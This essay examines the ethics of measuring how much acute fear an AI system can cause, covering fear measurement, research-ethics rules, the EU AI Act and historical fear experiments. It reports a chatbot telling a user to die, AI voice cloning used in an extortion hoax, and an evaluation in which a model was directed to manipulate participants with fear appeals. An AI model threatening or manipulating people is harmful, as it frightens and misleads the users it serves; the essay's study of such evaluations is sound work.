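# Ethical limits on measuring an AI's capacity to cause acute fear in human subjects

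## What is being measured, and why is measuring it an ethical problem?

AI systems can frighten people. A chatbot can threaten its user, and a voice generator can help a criminal imitate a crying child over the phone. Evaluations are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and developers and governments already run them for abilities such as hacking and persuasion. An evaluation of the ability to frighten people would measure how much acute fear a system can cause, in whom, and under what conditions.

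Measuring an AI's capacity to cause acute fear is an ethical problem because the outcome being measured is itself the harm. An evaluator can test whether a model can break into computers by using a machine nobody minds losing, but no person is expendable in that way. The most direct test of whether an AI can terrify people is to let it try, and it harms them if it succeeds.

Researchers at Google DeepMind faced the same problem when they studied manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) hold that inducing real harm in an experiment on people is indefensible, so they settled for "low-level ostensible harm". In one task, participants could give up some of a $3 bonus to a non-profit that did not exist, and they learned the truth in a debriefing. The surrendered bonus is a proxy, a measure used in place of the outcome of interest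 because that outcome is harmful or hard to measure.

The bar on harm still permits some unpleasantness. Sarigiannidis, Grillon and colleagues (2020), in *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect*, gave volunteers electric shocks that each volunteer had rated 8 on a scale where 10 approached the most they could tolerate. An ethics committee approved the procedure. Mild, controllable fright is therefore ordinary laboratory practice, but the fright that worries an evaluator of AI is much more intense.

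### Why anyone would want the measurement

In June 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee about a call she had received that January. She heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing, and then a man demanded a ransom. Her daughter was safe on a ski trip. DeStefano believed the callers had cloned the girl's voice with AI.

In another well-known kind of case, a chatbot frightens its user without a criminal being involved. In November 2024 CBS News reported that Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini chatbot for coursework when it called him a burden on society and told him to die. Reddy said the message scared him for more than a day. Google said the reply broke its policies.

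Both stories are anecdotes, and neither establishes how much acute fear an AI can cause. Telephone kidnapping hoaxes are older than voice cloning, so DeStefano's call cannot show how much fear the technology added. Reddy's account describes one person's reaction to one message and doesn't indicate how most people would have reacted.

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) tries to give emotional harms a place in safety research. It proposes the term "affective safety" for the risks that exist only because humans have emotions. It calls a system affectively unsafe if the system tracks or influences people's emotional states and thereby causes harm, even in normal use. It cites a review of 144 open safety datasets, which found that most cover dangerous, toxic, biased or private content and very few address emotional harm.

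Acute fear fits the proposal somewhat awkwardly. Ifländer and colleagues care most about slow damage, such as dependence on a companion chatbot, and they think existing frameworks mostly cover the harm a single bad output can do. They seem to overestimate how well those frameworks cover fear. A content filter may well catch a death threat, but it does not measure how frightened the recipient would have been. The phrase "normal conditions" also suits Reddy's case better than DeStefano's, which was extortion.

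### Acute fear and the states close to it

Acute fear is a strong, short-lived response to a threat that a person perceives as present or imminent. State anxiety is apprehension at a given moment about a possible or uncertain threat, whereas trait anxiety is an anxious temperament. The distinction between fear and anxiety follows *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety* (LeDoux and Pine, 2016), which reserves "fear" for immediate or imminent threats and "anxiety" for those that are uncertain or distant in space or time. For example, a parent who hears a child screaming over the phone is afraid, while someone whose chatbot has vaguely threatened to expose a secret is more likely anxious.

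Sarigiannidis and colleagues induced anxiety and fear separately. For anxiety, they ran blocks of trials in which a shock could come at any moment. For fear, they showed a coloured pattern that a shock always followed. Participants meanwhile judged how long images stayed on a screen. They underestimated the durations under the unpredictable threat, with an effect size of 0.68 (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores). The researchers found no distortion under the certain threat. This is some evidence that the two states differ, though the two fear experiments had only 25 and 35 participants. Daugherty, Jacksack and colleagues (2025) note in *Association Between Sensation Seeking and Fear Response* that outside the laboratory, the two become harder to distinguish as a threat gets closer or more certain.

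Startle is a reflex. A slammed door makes people jump and blink before they have judged whether they are in danger, and the reaction can be over before any fear begins. An AI would need little skill to startle nearly everyone, since a sudden loud noise is enough.

Extreme fear can cause lasting trauma, though this is fairly uncommon. According to the review *Update on neurobiological mechanisms of fear*, about 70% of people in a 24-country survey had lived through trauma, while about 6% of the general population has post-traumatic stress disorder. The rate of the disorder reaches 25% in severely traumatised groups. Measuring acute fear is therefore not the same as measuring injury, but an evaluator who induces severe fear cannot promise that it will pass.

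Some people like being scared. Daugherty and colleagues observe that hang-gliding and BASE jumping attract people who score high on sensation seeking, the appetite for intense and risky experiences. A horror fan and the target of a ransom call may have equally fast pulses, but the fan chose the experience and can end it. An evaluator therefore needs to record whether people wanted the fright as well as how strong it was.

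### Which AI ability is in question

The question of how frightening an AI system is can be about its propensity or its efficacy. Propensity is how often the AI produces a given kind of behaviour, such as an appeal to fear, whatever the effect. Efficacy is how much the AI's behaviour changes what people feel, believe or do. Akbulut and colleagues separated the two in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

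In the experiments on public policy, researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one condition and gave it only a covert goal in another. A second language model counted the tactics, which appeared in 30.3% of responses in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Appeals to fear were among the most frequent in both. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how much people changed their minds or acted on the model's advice. Participants were less likely to come to agree with the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear.

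That last result is a correlation from an exploratory analysis, and the model may have used fear when a participant was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also measured beliefs and actions, not how afraid anyone was, and a person can be badly frightened and still refuse to sign a petition. Their study shows that a count of manipulative tactics is a poor guide to persuasion, but whether a count of threats is an equally poor guide to fear would have to be tested separately.

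It also matters who is harmed. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes misuse, where a user deliberately turns a model on other people, from unintended harm to the user. DeStefano's case is misuse, while Reddy's is unintended harm. The DeepMind experiments cover only a model that manipulates the person it is talking to.

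For misuse, the natural quantity is a comparison. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call it harmful capability uplift and write it as a ratio:

U = (performance of person with AI) / (performance of person without AI)

A ratio (U) of 1 means that the AI added nothing. In an invented example, a hoax caller working alone brings listeners to an average of 20 on a 0–100 fear scale, and the same caller using a cloned voice brings them to 60, so U is 3. But the top of the scale limits how high the ratio can go. If the caller alone already brings listeners to 60, U can't exceed about 1.7, however much fear the cloned voice causes. For fear, it would be sensible to report the two averages as well as the ratio.

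Misuse also makes the ethics harder, because the volunteer who uses the AI in such an experiment is not the person who feels the fear. Researchers would have to recruit that person as well. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge "serious ethical constraints" on live trials of malicious tasks and recommend safe proxy tasks instead.

### How researchers measure fear

Clinical researchers have long divided fear into three components: the subjective apprehension of threat, bodily arousal, and attempts to avoid the threat. *The ecology of human fear* attributes this division to the psychologist Stanley Rachman. Researchers measure each component with different instruments.

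In self-report measures, people rate their own feelings. The state scale of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI) has 20 items about how a person feels right now, such as "I feel frightened". People rate each one from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much so"), so totals run from 20 to 80. In Daugherty and colleagues' sample of students, women averaged 34 and men 29 before anything alarming had happened. On the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), people rate single words from 1 to 5. Its negative scale includes "scared" and "afraid" but also "guilty" and "hostile", so an insulting chatbot could raise the total without frightening anyone. Distress ratings are single numbers from 0 to 100. They are quick enough to repeat every minute or so, but they don't separate fear from disgust or grief.

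All of these measures depend on what people can and will report, and on when a researcher asks. Daugherty and colleagues had students walk a virtual plank at the top of a skyscraper. The first 21 filled in the STAI on a laptop afterwards. The researchers then began to worry that relief was affecting the answers, so they asked the remaining 36 the questions aloud while the students still stood at the end of the plank. The same worry applies to any study that waits until the end of a conversation to ask whether the AI was frightening.

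Bodily measures do not require subjects to describe what they feel. Skin conductance rises when sweat glands become more active, and it tracks the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. Heart rate is easy to record, but it reflects many things, including movement and effort. To measure the startle blink, a researcher plays a burst of noise and records the muscle that closes the eye. People blink harder when they are already under threat, so the change in the reflex indicates their defensive state. None of these signals is specific to fear, since excitement and anger also raise skin conductance.

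Behaviour is what people do in response to the threat, such as backing away, freezing or quitting. The obvious behaviour to measure in an AI evaluation is closing the conversation. This would be a partial measure of fear of a menacing chatbot, since people also leave because they are bored. In a kidnapping hoax, staying could indicate fear instead, because a parent who believes the caller stays on the line.

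### How well the instruments agree

The three kinds of measure rise and fall together only loosely, so an evaluator can't simply choose the most convenient. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues (2022), in *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”*, report that self-reported fear shares only a modest part of its variance with other measures, 27–28% by the most optimistic estimates. Shared variance is the square of the correlation, so even those estimates imply a correlation of about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. Laulan, Millet and Rimmele (2026), in *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging*, describe the correlations between feelings and signals such as heart rate in young adults as small to moderate. Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, see little evidence in past experiments that feelings and such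 signals cohere at all.

In the plank study, Daugherty and colleagues expected students who reported more fear to show larger bodily reactions. The plank raised reported fear, heart rate and breathing on average, but individual students' reports did not correlate with either bodily measure. Only about three dozen of the 57 students had physiological recordings, and a sample that small would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more often than not. The result is therefore as consistent with a weak link as with no link.

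Different bodily signals do not always respond equally to the same threat, either. In *Causal Interactive Links Between Presence and Fear in Virtual Reality Height Exposure*, the height manipulation accounted for a large part of the variation in skin conductance (a partial eta squared of 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1) and far less of the variation in heart rate (0.14). In *Stretch‐Induced Muscle Responses Under Threat Versus Safety*, threat raised skin conductance responses but had no detectable effect on the slowing of the heart or on how people performed a reaching task.

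Other studies have found that self-reports and skin conductance do correlate. *The ‘Threat of Scream’ paradigm* found a correlation between reported anxiety and skin conductance level when participants were under threat of unpredictable recorded screams. *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates*, a brain-imaging study, found a correlation of 0.43 between fear ratings and skin conductance. That figure compares averages across all participants for 30 categories of image, and averaging removes much of the noise in individual readings. It supports the claim that scarier images make people sweat more, but it doesn't show that skin conductance can be used to tell how afraid a particular person is.

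### Do bodily responses measure fear at all?

Researchers dispute why the measures disagree. LeDoux and Pine argue that they reflect two brain systems. One, mostly beneath the cortex and including the amygdala, detects threats and drives bodily and behavioural defences, largely without awareness. The other, in the cortex, produces the conscious feeling, which they argue is the only thing that should be called "fear". As evidence, they cite the weak correlations and patients with amygdala damage who can still feel fear and panic. They also cite experiments in which threatening images, shown too briefly to notice, triggered bodily responses in people who reported no fear.

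Fanselow and Pennington (2018), in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, reject this view. They hold that a single "central fear generator" produces feelings, bodily changes and behaviour together, and that the three correlate "quite well" after allowing for measurement error. If an unnoticed image makes someone sweat without feeling afraid, they argue, the feeling may need a stronger signal from the generator than sweating does. They also cite S.M., a woman without a working amygdala, who showed no fear of live snakes or a haunted house and reported hardly any. They distrust self-report because a soldier may understate fear and a patient who wants medication may overstate it.

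LeDoux and Pine say that the defensive system contributes to feelings indirectly, but Fanselow and Pennington exaggerate this view, treating it as a claim that feelings and bodily responses are independent. The sharper disagreement is over whether fear sometimes occurs without the bodily response, as it should if there are two systems. Fanselow and Pennington wrote that they knew of no data showing this. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues, who include LeDoux, cite patients who reported high fear under threat while their heart rate or skin conductance stayed normal or even low. These patients seem to be examples of fear without the bodily response, although a study that records one or two signals cannot exclude a response elsewhere in the body.

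The harm in DeStefano's story is what she felt, so anyone evaluating an AI for that harm has to ask people what they feel, whichever neuroscientific theory is right. Bodily measures are still useful for checking whether people understate or exaggerate their fear. Even Fanselow and Pennington, who trust these measures more, warn against relying on any one measure and suggest using several.

### Two kinds of validity

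Predictive validity is how well a proxy forecasts the outcome it stands for. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is said to measure. In a hypothetical test, an evaluator scores how frightening two chatbots are by how much they raise users' heart rates. The first tells fast, silly jokes and raises heart rates by 12 beats a minute. The second calmly recites the user's home address and raises them by 4. By this score, the first chatbot is more frightening. The score has poor construct validity because it captures any kind of arousal, not only fear.

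The evaluator switches to a 0–100 fear rating and, to spare users distress, replaces their real address with one they know is fictional. The rating may now accurately capture the slight unease users feel. But a better questionnaire cannot establish the rating's predictive validity, which is whether it forecasts how users would react to seeing their own address from a system they believed was serious.

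Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a proxy task should predict more than 25% of the variance in performance on similar tasks, in data not used to fit the prediction, before anyone relies on it. The best estimates for bodily measures and self-reported fear, at 27–28%, would barely meet that standard, and they come from people whose fear researchers could measure both ways at the same moment. For severe fear, researchers have no such second measurement to check a proxy against. The proposed remedy is to validate the proxy on safe tasks that are progressively less like it, then extend the result to the dangerous task according to how similar that task is. This last step is an extrapolation, and checking it would require running the experiment the proxy was meant to avoid.

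## What do research-ethics rules allow, and whom do they bind?

Research-ethics rules allow researchers to frighten people mildly with little formality, and more strongly with review and consent. They nearly rule out tricking people into severe distress, which a realistic test of a kidnapping hoax would require. Most of these rules do not bind a private company that tests its own AI with its own money.

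### The Belmont principles

Research ethics in the United States rests largely on the Belmont Report, which a national commission completed in 1979. Congress created the commission after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left poor black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The report, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*, names three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

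Respect for persons means letting people decide what happens to them, and protecting those who cannot decide for themselves. In practice, this requires informed consent. The commission allowed researchers to keep part of a study secret only if the secrecy is truly necessary, hides no risk that is more than minimal, and comes with a plan for debriefing. A surprise kidnapping hoax fails this test because it hides the risk of terror. Researchers could instead warn volunteers that they may get a frightening call in the next week, and conceal only the day and the story. This would disclose the risk but probably weaken the fear.

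The commission also wanted researchers to answer direct questions about a study truthfully. This is awkward for researchers testing an AI, because a subject threatened by a chatbot may well ask it whether the threat is part of the experiment. The researchers control the chatbot, so if it says no, they have in effect lied. If it says yes, much of the fear they are trying to measure goes away.

Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm, maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. The commission thought the interests of people other than the subjects could sometimes justify a risk on their own, so protecting future victims of AI-assisted extortion can count in a study's favour. But it also told researchers to ask whether they need human subjects at all, so an evaluator who skips the available substitutes has not met the standard.

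Akbulut and colleagues cite the Belmont Report when they call it indefensible to induce real harm in an experiment on people. Their position is stricter than the report's. The commission that wrote it ruled out "brutal or inhumane treatment" absolutely, but where a study carried a significant risk of serious impairment, it asked review committees to be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification, which implies that some such studies could pass. The stricter position is easier to defend for fear studies than for drug trials, where injury is accidental, because a fear study has to cause distress to succeed.

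Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. The commission warned against choosing subjects because they are easy to find or easy to manipulate. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for low pay, are easy to find. Frightening low-paid workers in India to make a chatbot safer for subscribers in California would be hard to defend.

Yet a sample of calm, prosperous volunteers would reveal little about the people an AI could hurt most. The commission held that less burdened groups should accept the risks first, unless the research directly concerns a condition of the more burdened group. An anxiety disorder could be such a condition in a fear study, but it also makes a person more likely to be harmed.

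### What counts as minimal risk

The federal regulations known as the Common Rule put these principles into practice. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) and the official Code of Federal Regulations (2020) both define risk as minimal when the "probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort anticipated in the research" are no greater "in and of themselves" than those "ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

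The minimal-risk threshold matters mainly because an institutional review board (IRB) can relax some requirements for studies below it. The IRB can let a single experienced reviewer approve some kinds of minimal-risk study without a full meeting. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"*, a reference page for clinical researchers, explains that the IRB can also waive or modify informed consent for some of these studies. A deceptive study usually needs such a modification, because people who have been told a false story have not received all the information that consent normally includes. The Common Rule therefore leaves very little room for deception once the expected fright exceeds minimal risk, although an IRB may still approve a study that frightens people without deceiving them.

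Guidance from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) treats the potential for negative effects as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. If one chatbot makes half its users slightly uneasy (severity 2 on an invented 0–100 scale) and another gives 1 user in 100 a panic attack (severity 100), the result is 1 for both. Few committees would treat the two chatbots alike, so a proposal for a fear study should state the worst plausible reaction as well as the average.

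The definition also leaves open whose daily life sets the standard. It could be the life of the people in the study (the relative reading) or that of an ordinary healthy person, whoever the subjects are (the absolute reading). The University of Washington takes the absolute reading in its definition of *minimal risk*, and it uses the Common Rule's definition even for studies that federal rules do not cover.

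The relative reading has some appeal in medicine, because one more blood test adds little to the life of a patient who has one every week. But content moderators read death threats at work, and people with violent ex-partners may receive them at home. If their own lives set the standard, researchers could threaten them more severely than anyone else and still call the risk minimal. The absolute reading avoids this by applying the same standard to everyone. It also protects people who are unusually easy to frighten, because the harm researchers expect for them is more likely to exceed that standard.

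Neither reading settles which frights are ordinary. It seems reasonable to count a fright as ordinary only if it resembles everyday ones both in how real the threat appears and in how fast the heart beats. Many people watch horror films, but they choose the film and know that it is fiction, so equally strong fear of a threat that seems real may not be part of daily life. Scam calls are also common, but very few of them convince a parent that a child is in danger.

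The University of Portland's *Minimal Risk* page defines the term more strictly: participants feel no pain, and no emotional arousal or stress beyond what people typically expect in everyday life. The electric shocks that Sarigiannidis and colleagues gave their volunteers would exceed minimal risk under this definition because they were painful, but an ethics committee approved them. Exceeding minimal risk therefore brings closer scrutiny but does not rule a study out.

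When research needs IRB approval, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Whether a volunteer's consent can justify severe fear is a separate dispute. Under the Common Rule, IRBs are also not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A study that identified the most terrifying things a chatbot can say would be useful to extortionists, but an IRB is supposed to leave that danger out of its assessment, so someone else has to decide whether the results are safe to publish.

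### Could a frightening chat be exempt?

One exemption from most of the Common Rule covers research using "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. They must be unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect, and the researcher must have no reason to expect that people will find them offensive or embarrassing. Only adults who agree in advance can take part. Researchers can deceive participants about the study's nature or purpose only if the participants agreed to take part knowing that they would be deceived. The regulation's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles in noisy conditions.

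HHS's advisory committee on human research (2017) wrote ten questions to help researchers apply the exemption. The committee accepted mild, passing discomfort, such as the stress of a timed task, and took "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours on a single day. In its most relevant example, a member of the research team poses as a prospective date on a simulated dating app and rejects every student who takes part. The students have agreed to let the researchers withhold some of the study's aims and methods. The committee still refused the exemption, because the study aims to provoke an emotional response to rejection and many students would probably feel ashamed or humiliated, even though some would guess that the rejection was staged.

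A chatbot that told a willing adult a ghost story would probably count as benign, since the fear is mild and the listener knows the story is invented. A chatbot that made a convincing threat would not, even if the user had agreed to some deception. Cases between these are hard to judge in advance. If a chatbot hints that it knows more about the user than it should, whether that is benign depends on how frightened people become. A researcher who doesn't know has good reason to ask for a full review.

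The exemption also limits researchers to collecting data through spoken or written answers, data entry, and observation or recording. The committee excluded even very low-risk sensors on the body, including fitness trackers. The ghost-story study could therefore be exempt if it used a questionnaire, but not if it used a heart-rate strap. This is slightly odd, since a strap adds almost no risk. An exempt study of fear has to rely on what people report and how they visibly behave.

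HHS may soon revise the Common Rule to expand exemptions for certain low-risk research, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, lists the revision as a proposed rule in preparation. HHS had not published it as of 20 September 2026, according to Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026). The revision would probably be of little help to an evaluator who wants to cause strong fear, because such a study is not low-risk.

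### Deception and debriefing

The 2017 version of the American Psychological Association (APA) ethics code sets a more specific rule for psychologists. It allows deception only when a study's value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Whatever the study's value, psychologists may not deceive prospective participants about research that is "reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress".

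A psychologist who reasonably expects a chatbot to be only mildly frightening may test it with a deceptive story. If the participants are terrified, the psychologist can no longer expect mild effects, and repeating the study would break the rule against deceiving people about research expected to cause severe distress. Deceptive experiments can therefore establish that an AI's ability to frighten people is weak, but they can't properly measure an effect that researchers already expect to be severe.

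The APA's limit applies to deception, not to distress itself, so a researcher can tell volunteers honestly that an experiment will be very frightening and then run it with an ethics committee's approval. Sarigiannidis and colleagues' volunteers, for example, knew they would get shocks. Honesty works well for shocks, which hurt even when people expect them, but much less well for a hoax, which frightens people only while they believe it.

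The APA requires psychologists who deceive participants to explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably at the end of each person's participation and no later than the end of data collection. They must also let participants withdraw their data, and take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know of and to minimise any harm they discover. For a fear study, the latest permitted moment is far too late, because a participant could spend weeks believing that a stranger has their address while other volunteers take part.

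Akbulut and colleagues ended their sessions with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood it. The quiz improves on a page of text that people can skip. In a fear study, however, it would show only that participants knew the threat was false, and they could know that and still be afraid. The evaluator would need to measure their fear again before letting them go.

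Australia's National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research distinguishes between harm, discomfort and inconvenience. *Adolescents’ reactions to participating in ethically sensitive research* (Hasking, Tatnell and Martin, 2015) quotes an edition that lists feelings of "worthlessness, distress, guilt, anger or fear" as examples of psychological harm. The same edition gives anxiety during an interview as an example of discomfort, and treats a reaction as harm once it becomes distress. The American definition of minimal risk groups "harm or discomfort" together and compares both with what people ordinarily encounter in daily life. An Australian committee would first ask whether the expected reaction is discomfort or harm, and researchers who set out to cause acute fear would have trouble arguing that it was only discomfort.

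Hasking and colleagues gave 1,973 Australian adolescents a questionnaire about mental health, self-harm and suicide. Most enjoyed taking part, but about 15% said it had worried or upset them, and these participants reported poorer psychological functioning than their peers. An ethics committee should therefore expect a menacing chatbot to upset some people, and should ask who is likely to react worst.

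### Who has to follow the rules

The Common Rule covers research that participating federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate, including a university's federally funded experiment or one run by a federal agency's own AI evaluators. But it excludes authorised operational activities that support intelligence, defence and other national security missions, and each agency decides which of its activities qualify. An intelligence agency that tested a chatbot's ability to intimidate people could therefore decide that the test does not count as research.

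Many universities apply the same standards to all their research, whoever pays for it. Journals and conferences add some pressure by commonly asking authors whether an ethics committee reviewed their experiments. The APA's code binds the association's members, and some state licensing boards enforce it against psychologists, but it does not bind a software engineer who designs the same experiment.

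Ghose's *An Overhaul for Human Research?* describes a proposal that regulators considered earlier, which would have extended the rules to every study at a federally funded institution, including those funded by a drug company or other outside source. The 2018 text does not include this general extension. Even if it did, it would not cover an AI company that takes no federal research money.

Some states go further than the federal government. Maryland requires anyone who conducts research on human subjects there to follow the federal regulations, regardless of funding. Virginia has its own consent and review requirements for research that federal rules do not cover. Such laws are hard to apply to online experiments, because a company in California may not know which of its participants are in Maryland. Australia's code, like the US federal rules, binds institutions mainly through research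 funding. British law requires ethics review for clinical trials and some other health research, but not for an ordinary behavioural experiment by a company.

This leaves a large gap for private product testing. The gap became widely known in 2014, after Facebook published an experiment on its users' emotions. A company can also describe a test as quality control on one product rather than research, which the Common Rule defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". That definition gives companies a perverse reason not to publish their results, though the label rarely changes a company's legal duties when the test is privately funded.

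Terrifying strangers can still be illegal where research-ethics rules do not apply. Threats can be crimes, victims can sue for emotional distress, and consumer-protection agencies can act against deceptive practices. But these laws mostly take effect after someone has been hurt, whereas an ethics committee can stop an experiment before it begins.

### Workers who are exposed without being subjects

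Even where the Common Rule applies, it does not protect everyone who encounters a frightening AI. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, for instance by interacting with them. The people who talked to DeepMind's model were subjects in this sense, since the researchers studied how their beliefs and choices changed. Akbulut and colleagues also had crowd workers label manipulative tactics in conversations, as part of 5,401 annotations for checking an automated judge. People who do only this kind of work usually don't count as subjects, because their labels are information about the model's output rather than about the workers.

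The same is true of red-teamers, whom developers pay to provoke harmful behaviour from a model so that they can fix it. A red-teamer might spend a day getting a chatbot to produce increasingly convincing death threats. The developer records what the chatbot wrote, not how the red-teamer felt. If the developer began to study the red-teamer's fear to draw general conclusions, the red-teamer would become a subject, which gives developers a slight incentive not to ask about it.

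Annotating disturbing content can seriously harm the people who do it. In January 2023 *Time* reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to read and label graphic descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Workers interviewed by the magazine said the job had scarred them mentally. The article concerns disturbing content in general, not acute fear, and interviews can't establish how common the injuries were. Still, it gives reason not to assume that a study becomes harmless once annotators replace participants.

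Employment law offers annotators and red-teamers some protection, but many are contractors and have less of it than employees. An evaluator can voluntarily provide much of the missing protection by warning them about the material, letting them refuse tasks without losing pay, limiting their hours and asking afterwards how they are. A careful ethics committee would demand roughly the same protections for research subjects.

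### Review inside a company

Google DeepMind's own Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee (HuBREC) supervised the manipulation experiments. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as an internal review board chaired by independent academics. The Common Rule requires an IRB to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no ties to the institution. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflicting interest. The rule does not require an outside chair, so HuBREC goes further on this point than an ordinary IRB has to.

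There is a decent case for company-run review. Without it, a private experiment would probably get no review at all. A committee inside the company can see unreleased models, talk to the people who built them, and learn, for example, that a model behaves worse after an hour than after five minutes. A university committee that mostly reads surveys and medical protocols may not know to ask about that. Universities also review their own staff's research, and they too have grants and reputations at stake.

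The case against a company's voluntary ethics committee is that the conflict of interest extends to the whole company. If a fear study could delay a product, the company has a financial reason to prefer a gentle study that finds little, and excluding one conflicted committee member does not remove that pressure. A company that wants an impressive safety paper may instead favour a harsher experiment. An IRB under the Common Rule must have procedures for reporting serious problems, and any suspension of its approval, to federal officials. A voluntary committee has no such duty, and the company can change its powers or close it. Google closed an outside advisory council on AI ethics in April 2019, just over a week after announcing it, although the cause was a protest over the council's membership.

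Internal review with independent chairs seems adequate for experiments like DeepMind's, in which participants risked a $3 bonus, but not for an experiment that might leave people terrified. A company planning such an experiment should submit it to an outside committee that can reject it, and should publish the committee's decision with the results. Commercial review boards, which already review studies for drug companies, could do this. But they depend on their clients' fees, so outside review reduces the conflict of interest without removing it.

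### What European law asks for

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if a technique impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. That harm can include harm to psychological health. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

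Causing fear is therefore not enough on its own to break the Article 5 ban. A companion chatbot that falsely threatened to publish a user's secrets unless they renewed a subscription could well break it, because it would use fear to force a decision. The Gemini message that told Vidhay Reddy to die probably would not, because it is hard to identify a decision it distorted. An evaluator who relied on Article 5 to define harm would miss cases like Reddy's.

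The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and conduct adversarial testing, which they can do without involving members of the public. It does not require any developer to test for manipulation by manipulating people. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not cover research and testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It generally requires informed consent for real-world trials of certain high-risk systems, such as those employers use in hiring, but ordinary chatbots are not in that category.

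A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on general-purpose models. Akbulut and colleagues say both the Act and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. This description fits Article 5 better than it fits the code, under which developers should assess whether a model could enable the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, especially among large populations or powerful decision-makers. A model frightening one parent is therefore not the code's main concern. The code accepts several methods of assessment, including benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people, so a developer can follow it without measuring fear in human beings.

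## What did Milgram's and other frightening experiments do to their participants?

In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers terrified some participants on purpose and badly distressed others as a side effect. Most seem to have recovered quickly, and many later said they were glad to have taken part. But the evidence comes mostly from the researchers themselves, who had reasons to find no harm. At least a few participants were still upset decades later.

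### A staged electrical fault

To find out whether fear and anger produce different bodily reactions, the psychologist Albert Ax provoked both in the same people (*The Physiological Differentiation between Fear and Anger in Humans*, 1953). His 43 participants thought they were in a study of high blood pressure and only had to lie on a bed and listen to music while a machine recorded their heart rate, breathing, skin conductance and other signals.

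To frighten participants, Ax ran a weak current through a wire attached to the little finger. When a participant mentioned it, the experimenter acted surprised, checked the wiring, set off sparks near the bed and exclaimed that there was a dangerous high-voltage short circuit. About five minutes later, he removed the wire and said the danger was over. One woman begged him to take the wires off, and another participant later admitted thinking it might be time to die.

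In Ax's experiment, an assistant provoked anger by posing as a rude and incompetent technician. Seven of the 14 physiological scores differed between fear and anger, which suggests that several signals together can at least distinguish the two.

Ax's participants learned within minutes that they were safe, but there seems to be no record of how they felt weeks later. His study therefore can't show whether five minutes of expecting a fatal shock does lasting damage.

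### Soldiers who thought their lives were in danger

The US Army wanted to know why trained soldiers often perform badly in combat. Its contractor, the Human Resources Research Office, first tried to frighten soldiers with realistic exercises. *Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* (Berkun, Bialek and Berry, 1959) describes how soldiers crossed rope bridges about 60 feet up while explosives went off and live rounds passed overhead. Most said they found it exciting and enjoyable. In another attempt, soldiers who endured three days of harassment, cold rations and little sleep tended to be less upset than a second group who played cards and relaxed.

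The researchers concluded that soldiers did not believe the army would expose them to real harm outside combat. They therefore began to stage accidents. *Experimental studies of psychological stress in man* (Berkun, Bialek and colleagues, 1962) gives the fullest account of these experiments, which were meant to arouse fear of death or injury.

In one experiment, soldiers boarded an aircraft, supposedly for a study of altitude, and then heard that engine and landing-gear trouble would force a crash landing. In another, each soldier sat alone at a radio post in a remote canyon, watching for aircraft in what he took to be a field exercise. After about 25 minutes, he heard over the radio that artillery shells were landing in the wrong place. Hidden explosives then began going off near him. His transmitter appeared to fail, and headquarters said it had lost his position and could rescue him only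 if he repaired the radio. This lasted another 40 minutes.

The researchers timed the repairs as a disguised test of performance. Ten of the 29 men in the experimental group ran away, while none of the 40 in the comparison groups did. Yet on a stress scale from 1 to 11, the experimental group averaged 8.2 and the comparison groups 7.1, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. A psychologist had walked up to the men before they filled in the scale, so they may already have felt safer. The comparison groups had also been camping in heat and dust, which may have raised their scores. An evaluator who relied on this questionnaire alone could easily have missed fear strong enough to make a third of the experimental group flee.

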